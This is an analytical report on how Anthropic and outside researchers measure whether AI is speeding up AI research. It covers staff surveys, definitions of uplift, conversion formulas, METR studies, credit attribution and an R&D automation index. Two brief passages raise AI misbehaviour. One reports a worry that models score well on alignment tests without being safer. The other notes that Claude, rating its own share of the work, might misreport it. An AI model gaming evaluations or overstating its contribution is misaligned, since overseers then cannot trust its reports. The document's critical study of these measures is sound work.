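The officer's judgement draws on much more than a survey can. By the time Anthropic published its finding, staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally for six weeks, since February 24, on real projects where failures were obvious. Those failures are hard to turn into a score. A model might write excellent code for a week and then waste a day on an experiment that any experienced colleague would have dropped. Someone who has seen this twenty times has good grounds for saying the model can't run a project, even without a score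 to cite.

Anthropic defended its growing use of judgement in the Opus 4.6 card by pointing out that it already relies on experts to assess other risks. The parallel is only partial, because in those fields the company also brings in outside experts to test its models and runs uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. In AI research, the experts are mostly its own employees, and uplift trials take time away from their work.

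Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes three excerpts, which outsiders can inspect, illustrating the model's shortcomings compared with the company's researchers and engineers. The excerpts show that these failures occur, but not how often. A company could also find three embarrassing episodes in any human researcher's work, and readers have no comparable excerpts from junior staff.

Nobody can check a judgement that a model "does not seem close" to replacing staff the way an auditor can check a warranty estimate against past repair bills. The officer who made it may well be right, and may have thought harder about the question than anyone else, but an officer who wanted a low answer could write the same sentence as an honest one.

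### The August determination

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic still concluded that no model had reached the level, but with less confidence. It said this was because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios.

Anthropic said it was "less confident" because its tests no longer registered improvement. That makes a low finding less certain, but it doesn't show how much closer the models have come. Anthropic published no probability, so readers can't tell whether its confidence fell from 95% to 90% or from 80% to 55%.

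The report did include a test that models could still fail, CoBench, on which Model 2 scored 62.8%. It consists of problems that arose in the company's own research and that staff had already solved, and the score is the share for which a model can find the root cause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Model 2's result is much better evidence than a result on a saturated test, because the model could have passed and didn't.

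Both the questions and the pass mark involve choices, though. Anthropic removed problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. A model that reliably solves 40 of 100 problems and half of the other 60 would score 70% on the full set but 50% on the filtered one. The filter makes sense because it removes questions that no longer separate strong models, but a score means little unless the pass mark is given with it. The 85% pass mark is also a judgement about how much diagnosis a researcher's job involves. Finding the cause of a known problem is easier to score than deciding which problem deserves a year of work, which is where Anthropic says its models are weakest.

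Mowshowitz reports that staff opinion had also shifted, with substantial numbers of engineers now thinking the models might be able to replace junior employees within several months. He found the failures that Anthropic described no worse than he would expect from a junior employee. Answers like these would have made the determination very hard to defend under the February rules, but under the rules in force in August they counted as progress towards a level that also covers senior staff.

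Anthropic's stated purpose for the level makes its lower confidence easier to accept. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the company describes the main danger as a runaway process that multiplies effective scale by roughly 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, effective scale grows ninefold. Because 9³ is 729 and 9¹⁰ is about 3.5 billion, the runaway process would compress roughly three to ten ordinary years of growth into one. A doubling compresses only two, so the company treats it as a possible early warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived. On this view, missing the exact month of the doubling isn't a disaster. But an early warning loses its value if the people watching for it need strong evidence before they sound it, and the company was admitting that its evidence had weakened.

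The August report also contains a review written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Mowshowitz mentions one of its objections, about the risk of misaligned models. A developer that knows how it will measure alignment may end up with models that score well without being safer, and Claude raised a version of this worry about Anthropic's tests. Anthropic published this substantive criticism, but Claude was reviewing its own developer and its own family of models. A model can catch contradictions in 186 pages faster than any person, but it can't tell outsiders whether the staff's daily experience supports the officer's judgement, because it would have to rely on what Anthropic wrote about that experience.

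### Whether staff overrate or underrate AI help

Much of this depends on how well people judge AI's effect on their own work. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 software developers. According to a later METR survey report, the developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by about 40 percentage points on average. With an error that large, someone could believe that AI had cut their working time by a fifth when it had added a fifth.

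That trial is now dated because it used much weaker tools, and METR has become more cautious about what it measured. The result depends on which tasks the trial includes. If developers list the tasks they would have done without AI, they leave out those that only became worth doing because AI made them easier. If they list the tasks they would do with AI, the list will be weighted towards those AI does quickly. METR thinks its two 2025 trials probably used a mixture of these approaches, which makes the results hard to interpret. It also expects such trials to become more expensive, because the extra effort of doing tasks without AI will keep growing.

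Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much AI had increased the value of their work and how much it had sped up their tasks. Speed can overstate the gain in value because, once AI makes a task easy, people may do it even if it matters little. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long but isn't important to the project. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

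METR has some reason to think that even the lower figures are too high. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It also doubted the claims of two others, and only one of the seven seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who find AI useful may have been more willing to answer.

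METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly prefers the explanation that they corrected their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may have corrected too much, or their work may suit AI less well. If METR's preferred explanation is right, what people have in mind when they answer can shift the result considerably. The title of the survey given to Anthropic's staff named the safety standard at stake.

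These findings suggest that staff tend to overrate AI, which would make Anthropic's low survey results more reliable than they look. If people inclined to exaggerate still say that a model can't replace a colleague, it probably can't. The five higher answers about Opus 4.6 also fit this reading, because no sign emerged over the next three months that the model could replace a colleague.

Evidence on productivity estimates, such as the fourfold figure that Anthropic drew from a larger staff poll on Mythos Preview, doesn't transfer directly to the replacement surveys. Estimating how much AI helped last month is a different task from forecasting what a model could do after three months of better tools. Nobody has run a trial of such forecasts, and METR was especially sceptical that staff can judge the upper limits of a model they have barely used. People who have tried a new model for a fortnight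 with their usual prompts may well underrate it, for the same reasons that a test with a small budget does, even if they overestimate how much AI has already helped them.

Anthropic could check its forecasts more easily than its productivity estimates. It could ask the same people the same question every three months, keep their first answers, and compare them with what the models later did. METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants for this reason. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge value better than people reporting on themselves. At an AI developer, however, managers are closer to the people who would have to delay a model if the estimate were high.

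## What counts as a speedup, and how staff productivity becomes research progress

Even if every employee judged AI's help perfectly, a developer would still have to decide which quantity to ask about. "Speedup" can mean several things, and in the same office the largest measure can be many times the smallest. Anthropic's warning level concerns the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which no employee can observe directly. The company therefore has to estimate progress from what staff report, and that step leaves at least as much room for choice as the survey does.

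### One workplace, seven figures

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research separates four things that a company might mean by productivity uplift:

- Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- Serial labour acceleration is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what AI help gives them now.
- Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the company would have to multiply its staff, again without AI, to be equally well off. The new people would have the same mix of skills and knowledge as the current ones.
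- The share of work done by AI is a fraction, such as the proportion of code that a model writes.

None of these is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without AI help.

A hypothetical company shows how much the measures can differ. Before AI, one project took an engineer a 40-hour week, with 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, such as choosing experiments and reading the results. AI now writes 95% of the code and cuts coding time from 20 hours to two, so a project takes 22 hours. Each week, the engineer spends 33 hours finishing one and a half projects and the other seven on extras such as dashboards, which would have taken 70 hours by hand and add nothing to the research.

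| Measure | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Assumed | 95% |
| Speedup on coding alone | 20 hours ÷ 2 hours | 10× |
| Code produced per engineer | (30 + 70) hours' worth ÷ 20 | 5× |
| Current work acceleration | (60 + 70) hours ÷ 40 | 3.25× |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 1.8 times the staff, if output grows as headcount to the power 0.7 | 1.8× |
| Serial labour acceleration | 1.5 projects ÷ 1 project | 1.5× |
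| Progress multiplier | Greenblatt's formula, explained below | 1.2× |

All seven figures are true of the same week. The company could accurately tell investors that its engineers produce five times as much code and tell a regulator that AI speeds up its progress by about a sixth. The engineers write only 5% of the code, but they are 1.5 times as productive, not twenty times, because each project still needs 20 hours of work that AI doesn't do.

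Anthropic's real figures differ in the same way. In February, 16 employees estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% (about 2.5 times their old productivity) and a median of 100% (twice). In the same month, chief executive Dario Amodei guessed in a podcast interview that coding models gave a total speedup of 15% to 20%. According to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes about 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed Claude Code. These figures don't contradict each other, but each alone would give a reader a very different impression of the company.

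### The fourfold survey

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI help. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about 4x. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, and it limits the influence of a few very large ones. For answers of 1x, 4x and 16x, it is 4x, while the ordinary average is 7x.

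Anthropic then argued that a fourfold uplift on tasks does not make research four times as fast, partly because testing promising ideas in large experiments takes computing power. Using its own estimates of how progress responds to researchers' output, it put the progress multiplier below 2. It thought that doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift of about 40.

Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the figure of 4 measured. If it was serial labour acceleration, he said, it was alarming, and he would cut his median forecast for the automation of coding from four years away to about 1.3. His own guess was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees' estimates were closer to 1.5 than to 4.

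The invented company suggests how both could be right. Its engineers would truthfully report a speedup of 3.25 if they compared this week's work with the same work done by hand, even though their serial labour acceleration is only 1.5. METR's survey of technical workers found a similar gap between speed and value.

A company doesn't necessarily speed up by the average of its employees' speedups. If everyone produces experiments four times as fast but one team still approves large training runs at its old pace, requests for approval will pile up. Staff who have just received a new model may think first of the tasks it has greatly sped up and overlook the slower ones that now hold them up.

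Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the survey question, how long people spent on it, and what the company's leaders believed. He cared more about hearing from employees who understood the different notions of uplift than about an unbiased sample. A larger sample, which METR had asked for after the February survey, would not help if people answered the wrong question. Anthropic later published more detail on the survey in its system card for Opus 4.7.

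### From staff speed to research progress

Greenblatt published the model behind his conversion. It has three steps:

1. If all staff worked $S$ times faster and also had $S$ times as much computing power for experiments, research would go $S$ times faster.
2. If only the staff get faster, research goes $S^a$ times faster, where $a$ is the weight of labour, a number between 0 and 1. Computing power has the remaining weight, $1-a$. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function.
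3. Better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs account for the other third. AI help speeds up only the algorithms.

The progress multiplier $M$ is therefore

$$M = \tfrac{2}{3}\,S^{a} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Greenblatt prefers a weight of 0.55 and calls 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table also includes 0.25, the weight at which the formula would require an uplift of about 40. All the figures are calculated from Greenblatt's model, because Anthropic has not published its own.

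| Weight of labour ($a$) | Multiplier if $S$ = 1.55 | Multiplier if $S$ = 4 | $S$ needed for a multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 39 |
| 0.30 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.70 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

If staff worked at four times their unaided speed, whether the company's research pace doubled depends on the weight given to labour. Greenblatt's preferred weight gives a multiplier below 2, and his high weight gives one above 2. If the true figure was 1.55, the weight hardly matters, because the multiplier stays under 1.4 even if labour is the only input to research. Finding out what employees meant by 4 would therefore resolve more of the uncertainty than a better estimate of the weight.

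The third step involves another choice, whether to report the speedup in research on algorithms or in overall progress. At a weight of 0.55, a fourfold labour acceleration makes research on algorithms 2.14 times as fast but overall progress only 1.76 times as fast, so the choice determines whether a company's reported research speedup exceeds 2. Anthropic's level refers to aggregate AI capabilities, so overall progress is the right measure for that purpose.

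The split between algorithms and training runs is an estimate. In an earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt credited software with only two-fifths of progress, though he now considers the modelling in that post out of date. With that share and a weight of 0.55, a fourfold labour acceleration yields a multiplier of 1.46, and a multiplier of 2 requires an $S$ of nearly 10.

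As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model resembles his but uses different constants, would require a labour acceleration of about 8x to double the pace of progress. Published estimates of the required acceleration therefore range from about 5x to 8x, and Anthropic's figure is several times higher.

Anthropic may give labour a much lower weight than other modellers do. In that case, its own multiplier for Mythos Preview would have been about 1.3, and "below 2×" was imprecise. Or the survey's figure of 4 may not measure serial labour acceleration, so that 40 on the survey's scale corresponds to a far lower number on Greenblatt's. Greenblatt thought the second explanation would be reasonable if Anthropic stated it.

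An uplift of 4 seems far from 40, while a multiplier of 1.76 seems close to 2, so the choice of which comparison to report affects how worried readers will be. But nothing shows that Anthropic picked the number for its effect. If it had only wanted to look slow, it could have left out the fourfold figure, which was the most alarming number in the discussion.

Later events cast some doubt on the figure of 40. In METR's informal polls, staff put their uplift at about 12, far below 40, yet Anthropic declared its warning level met in November. The figure of 40 could still be right, because the November finding rested partly on expected progress, and informal polls may not measure what the April survey did. But the finding would have surprised a reader who was watching for 40.

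### How much weight labour deserves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to infer the weight of labour from a company's spending. A company that buys its inputs in the cheapest combination gets the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on staff as from the last dollar it spends on chips, since otherwise it would move money from one to the other. A 1% increase in an input then raises output by 1% times that input's share of total spending. If salaries are a third of the budget, 1% more labour yields about a third of a percent more research.

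They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. With $a$ at one-third, Greenblatt's formula gives a multiplier of about 1.4 for a fourfold labour acceleration, and a multiplier of 2 requires an $S$ of about 16. That $S$ is between Greenblatt's 5.3 and Anthropic's 40, so Anthropic's estimate looks high but not absurd.

This number is limited evidence because it is two years old and describes the cost of training models rather than all research spending. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Labour would probably make up a smaller share of a budget that included all those experiments.

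The link between spending shares and output also holds only for small changes. A fourfold increase in staff speed is large, and if researchers can't do much without more experiments, later increases in speed will add less output than the first. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour and computing power can replace each other was inconclusive.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs. A fixed stock of chips then supports more experiments each year, so computing power holds research back less than Greenblatt's formula implies. The formula describes the speed of research at one moment and leaves this effect out.

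AI help also takes up computing power that researchers could have used for experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding help had grown 100-fold in six months. They still assumed the share was small, because no developer publishes it.

Developers could narrow the range with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If managers answered that twice the researchers would give 1.3 times the progress, the weight of extra staff would be about 0.38, since 2 to the power 0.38 is about 1.3. The answers would still be guesses, but outsiders could put them into a formula and check the company's arithmetic. A more expensive option is to give research teams randomly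 chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve.

### Doubling the pace and sustaining it without help

Cunningham and colleagues use a different test from Anthropic's. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the company added no more staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. A company could double its pace without reaching that point, or reach it at a pace only slightly above normal if each new model helped enough with the next.

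They estimate the condition from three quantities:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort buys about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
- Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's public capability index by about 6.5 points.
- For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn make research effort about 2.7 times as large. That works out at about 15% per point.

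They then estimate how much each point has raised uplift so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI help. If uplift rose from none to fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Greenblatt's figure of 1.55 would give less than 3% per point.

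Even a figure that most outsiders consider too high falls short of the condition, which is fairly reassuring. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the paper's authors expect the return per point to be rising. If uplift had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the recent return would be about 19%, well above the threshold. This example is hypothetical because nobody has published uplift figures for each model on a consistent scale. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and described it as a first draft.

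### Faster than when

A speedup is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result as much as the weight given to labour does. The Mythos Preview survey compared staff with people who had no AI. Greenblatt's earlier definition used people with the AI systems available in January 2023 as the baseline, and OpenAI's lower warning level uses researchers as they worked in 2024. If AI made staff 1.3 times as productive in 2024 as they would have been without it, and makes them four times as productive now, the gain since 2024 is only about 3.1 times.

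The same problem affects comparisons of progress. Anthropic divides its history into a period before AI help, a chatbot period from 2023 to 2025, and a coding-agent period from 2025. A developer that takes the chatbot years as its normal pace includes some AI help in the baseline. If chatbots sped up progress by 10% and progress is now 2.1 times as fast as it was before any AI help, it is only 1.9 times as fast as in the chatbot years.

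Anthropic's policy guards against this by using the fastest extended rate of progress without significant AI contributions as its baseline. Someone still has to decide which contributions were significant. Using the fastest period instead of the average also makes a doubling harder to reach. If earlier periods ran at 14 and 17 points a year, doubling the average takes 31 points a year and doubling the fastest takes 34.

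A developer can also compare current progress with progress in a world without AI help, which gives a different answer when growth in computing power changes. Suppose growth in training runs falls to half its old rate while AI gives staff a fivefold labour acceleration at a weight of 0.55. The last term in Greenblatt's formula drops from one-third to one-sixth, and progress would run at 0.83 times its old pace without AI and 1.78 times with it.

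This company is working 1.8 times as fast as it did in the past and 2.1 times as fast as it would without AI, so whether it has reached a twofold speedup depends on the comparison. Anthropic's July policy uses the comparison with the past, while its August Risk Report said the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

When computing power grows more slowly than before, the August comparison is the stricter test, so a company that passes it would also pass the July one. So Anthropic gained nothing from the difference if its chip supply was growing more slowly. If its chip supply was growing faster, the August comparison would give the lower figure, and the July policy would rely on a separate judgement about how much of the faster pace came from automation.

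### For how long, and by how much

Anthropic and OpenAI both reasonably want to exclude brief bursts of progress. But new ideas usually get harder to find, so a one-time gain in researchers' productivity raises the pace of progress at first, and then the effect fades.

Cunningham and colleagues' equations show how quickly a speedup could fade. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, and keeping up the pace requires effort proportional to the efficiency already reached. If AI doubles research effort overnight and its help then stops improving, algorithmic progress runs twice as fast on the first day, 1.4 times as fast after six months and 1.2 times as fast after a year. A developer would report a doubling if it measured in the first month, but only a modest gain if it waited a year. In practice AI help keeps improving, which works against the fading,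 so these numbers describe one generation of AI help on its own.

Developers also have to decide whether to count a speedup they expect but have not yet seen. In the fuller results of Anthropic's Mythos Preview survey, Mowshowitz found an "extreme gap" between what staff thought the model could already do and what they thought likely within three months. Anthropic's level covers expected acceleration, so the company can reach a positive finding early, as it did in November. OpenAI's Critical level requires the faster pace to have already lasted several months.

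Six months at that pace is two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate, slightly less than the three years that critics of the level have calculated. That total assumes the pace jumps instantly from normal to fivefold. If it instead climbed steadily over a year and then held for six months, the climb would add 3 years of progress, for a total of 5.5 years. With an instant jump and only three months at the higher pace, the total would be 1.25 years. OpenAI could choose any of these readings without contradicting its text.

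Reaching a fivefold multiplier instead of a twofold one requires a disproportionately large increase in staff speed. In Greenblatt's formula, a multiplier of 5 requires $S^a = 7$. With his preferred weight of 0.55, staff would have to work about 34 times as fast as they would without AI, compared with 5.3 times for a doubling. With a weight of 0.3, the fivefold multiplier would require them to work about 660 times as fast. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold, so the 34 and 660 figures are rough.

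Even so, a developer whose staff report a fourfold uplift can rule out a fivefold pace with any weight in the table. If its threshold were twofold, it could not tell from the same evidence whether it had reached that pace.

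## Crediting progress to AI or to human staff

When a developer's research speeds up, AI is rarely the only thing that has changed. The company may also have hired people, bought chips or built better tools, so Anthropic tries to isolate the part that comes from AI, which it calls AI-attributable acceleration.

To measure AI's share of progress, a company needs a rule for dividing credit, but the categories overlap. If Claude wrote a tool that lets engineers start experiments twice as fast, the gain could count as better tools or as AI.

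### Three ways to divide the same work

Suppose a research team would produce 10 units of progress a month without AI, and the AI would produce 1 unit without the team. Together they produce 18 units, which is 7 more than the 11 they would produce separately.

| Method | AI's credit | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the AI and see how much output falls | 18 − 10 = 8 | 44% |
| Remove the staff and see what the AI still produces | 1 | 6% |
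| Average over the two orders of joining | (8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.5 | 25% |

The averaging method treats the contributors as if they joined one at a time. The AI adds 8 if it joins after the staff but only 1 if it goes first, in which case the staff add 17. A contributor's average addition over all possible orders is its Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share the gains from cooperation.

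The methods differ only in how they credit the 7 joint units. Measuring how much output falls without the AI credits all 7 to the AI, while doing the same for the staff credits all 7 to the staff. The Shapley value splits them equally. Better measurement would not settle how to divide them, because people can agree on all three outputs and still disagree about who should get credit for the 7.

The removal figures also total 138%, since output would fall by 44% without the AI and by 94% without the staff. Both statements are true, but a company that reported one of them as a share of the credit would be leaving out the other.

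Suppose a developer's staff would produce 10 units of output alone, its AI would produce 1 alone, and together they produce 18. The developer observes only the 18. It has to estimate staff-only output from years before AI help, and it could estimate AI-only output by letting AI agents work unsupervised. With four contributors, such as staff, AI, chips and data, there are 15 possible combinations, and the developer still observes only one.

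"Without AI" can mean either that a team never had AI or that it has just lost it. If a team produces 18 units of output with AI, it might have produced 10 had it never used AI. If it lost AI tomorrow, it might produce only 8 for a while, because it has organised its work around AI and stopped practising some skills. The AI's share of output would be 44% in the first case and 56% in the second.

### How the division affects the warning level

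Suppose AI capabilities are advancing at 2.4 times the old pace, a gain of 1.4. If the developer credits AI with 70% of the gain, AI contributes 0.98, and the AI-attributable pace is 1.98 times the old one. If it credits AI with 75%, the pace is 2.05. The pace reaches the threshold of 2 when AI's share is about 71%, and nobody can estimate the share that precisely when three reasonable methods give 6%, 25% and 44% for the same team.

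How much AI's share of the gain matters depends on whether Anthropic applies its April, July or August 2026 formulation. The August formulation compares the current pace with the pace without AI help. If AI accounts for 70% of the gain in this example, research without AI would run at 2.4 − (0.7 × 1.4) = 1.42 times the old pace, so AI makes research 2.4 ÷ 1.42 = 1.69 times as fast.

| Question | AI credited with 70% of the gain | AI credited with 75% of the gain |
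|---|---|---|
| April: does AI's part alone double the old pace? | 1.98, no | 2.05, yes |
| July: does the overall pace double, with AI a substantial cause? | 2.4, yes | 2.4, yes |
| August: is research twice as fast as it would be without AI? | 1.69, no | 1.78, no |

The July wording is the least sensitive to the exact share of the gain credited to AI, since almost anyone would call 70% substantial. But it replaces a calculation with the words "plausibly" and "substantial", so a developer that credited AI with 30% could argue either way.

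In its November investigation, METR tentatively estimated that AI help accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Applied to METR's central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, that share means AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times, and even a share of 100% would fall short of doubling it. At the upper end of METR's interval, 2.8 times, any share above 56% would mean AI had more than doubled the pace. Whether AI has doubled the pace therefore depends more on the uncertainty about the pace than on the uncertainty about AI's share.

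The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the pace at 1.7 times the old one, and METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). With an AI share of 80%, moving from 1.7 to 1.9 raises the AI-attributable pace from 1.56 to 1.72. Moving the share from 70% to 80% at a pace of 1.9 raises the AI-attributable pace only from 1.63 to 1.72.

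METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That rules out one rival to AI as the explanation, but new staff, better tools and good human ideas remain possible. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the apparent gain is a return to normal, and neither AI nor staff should get credit for it.

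### Why Anthropic credited the Mythos Preview gains to people

In April, Anthropic had to publicly divide credit between AI and its human staff for the first time. Its slope ratio had shown an upward bend at Claude Mythos Preview, and the company gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling. One was its conversion of staff productivity into research progress, and the other three concern who did the work.

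Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from the models available at the time, which were less capable than Mythos Preview. The company calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but readers of the system card cannot check the interviews themselves.

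The interviews have another weakness, which publishing them wouldn't fix. They covered the gains Anthropic could identify, which are probably the large and memorable ones. AI help may come mostly in small amounts, such as an experiment that starts a day sooner or a bug that an engineer doesn't have to find. A researcher can truthfully say that she had an idea without a model's help, even though AI-written code let her test it two months earlier. Interviews that ask who had the idea would miss the time saved.

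In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, Anthropic staff made several specific claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it was less clear who deserved the credit once the company reconstructed the full timeline.

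Anthropic admits that its focus on positive claims "provides some selection bias". Checking only these claims can reduce AI's credit but never increase it. Nobody rechecked the advances that staff had credited to themselves to see whether a model had contributed more than they remembered. Human discoveries also often look smaller on inspection, so some of the reduction may have had nothing to do with AI. Anthropic's follow-up to its February staff survey was also one-sided, as it questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk, a problem the company itself disclosed in April.

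Anthropic also argued that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before the model existed, so any AI help in building it came from earlier models. Even if AI had caused the bend, the company said, it would be evidence about those models and not the one under assessment, whose own contribution nobody had yet observed.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought this reasoning was backwards, because if weaker models had produced a large acceleration, stronger ones should produce an even larger one. He considered the flaw minor to moderate. The timing argument is right about which models could have helped, but it offers no reassurance about the level, which Anthropic describes as forward-looking. Reassurance about the next model has to come from evidence of what Mythos Preview can do, and for that Anthropic relied mainly on daily use.

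METR's later work somewhat supports the April attribution. According to Lorica, METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, so much of the research behind it must date from late 2025 or earlier. But METR's estimate is tentative and comes from an investigation in which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so outsiders can't use it as a fully independent check on the interviews.

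### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a different kind of measure, which sorts research work by how much of it AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the R&D Automation Index as a prototype that uses a scale from Epoch AI with levels from AL0 to AL5. Four of them are enough to follow the results:

- At AL0, AI plays no part in the work.
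- At AL3, AI collaborates with people. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI works alone. It finds a problem, decides what work the problem needs, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without a person being involved.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, then rates how far current AI automates each task from 0 to 5. It is named after O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. Epoch AI built the list from existing research and brainstorming, and invites corrections. It did so because forecasters mostly extrapolate trends that are easy to measure, but want to know how close AI is to doing AI research itself.

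Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, puts the share at 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise happened in about five months. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

These results resemble the three divisions in the invented example. Anthropic could truthfully say that AI does none of its research alone, leads a quarter of it, or takes a large part in more than 90% of it. All three figures describe the same month, but each would give readers a different idea of how close the company is to automated research.

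A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when a person can hand over most of it and supervise instead of directing closely. If many tasks were just short of that point in February, a modest improvement in the model would move them all at once. The jump from under 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that AI's contribution to progress grew 26-fold. A model could also become much more useful on tasks that stay at AL3 without changing the headline figure.

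The share of work credited to AI also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a team completes ten tasks in a month. Claude leads four that would each take a person an hour, and people lead six that take ten hours each. Claude leads 40% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only about 6% of the hours. If the company weighted the tasks by their importance to the next model, the figure would change again.

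In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports using its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal documents. This lets it rate far more records than a panel of staff could and repeat the exercise regularly. But Claude is then judging how much of the work it led, and it may overstate its share if the records include a finished result but omit the hours someone spent correcting it. It may also understate its share if staff no longer bother to mention routine AI help.

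Two simple checks would show how large these errors are. Staff could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic could also have one version of Claude rate the records from every month, because a newer version might rate the same records differently, which could create or hide part of a trend.

The index is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't always prefer modest figures, since a company trying to look slow would be unlikely to announce that Claude leads a quarter of its research. However, the warning level doesn't refer to the index, so the company doesn't have to act on a high score, and investors may like a high score.

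### Lines of code and OpenAI's research intern

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for the share of merged code written by Claude includes every line Claude wrote, no matter who decided the line was needed. The company used nearly the opposite rule in April, when it examined early claims about Mythos Preview and did not count carrying out a person's approach as a major independent contribution. If an engineer specifies a change and Claude writes all of it, the whole change counts toward Claude's share of the code, but under the April rule the engineer gets credit for the idea. Each rule suits its own question, but a reader who sees only the 80% figure could easily mistake it for Claude's share of Anthropic's research.

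The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much faster people work. In an earlier post, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa reached a higher figure from a related measure, the eightfold rise in the amount of code that each Anthropic contributor merges. Kwa (2026) accepts that this does not mean an eightfold rise in research, because coding is only part of the job. But he calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no other person did.

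The disagreement depends heavily on how useful the extra lines are. As a rough illustration, which is not Kwa's own model, suppose research output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code then gives 2.8 times the output. If half of the new code is worthless, the useful amount has grown fourfold and output has doubled. If three-quarters is worthless, output is 1.4 times what it was. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, so it doesn't fully accept the assumption of equal quality. It could narrow the range by checking how much of the new code it still uses a few months later.

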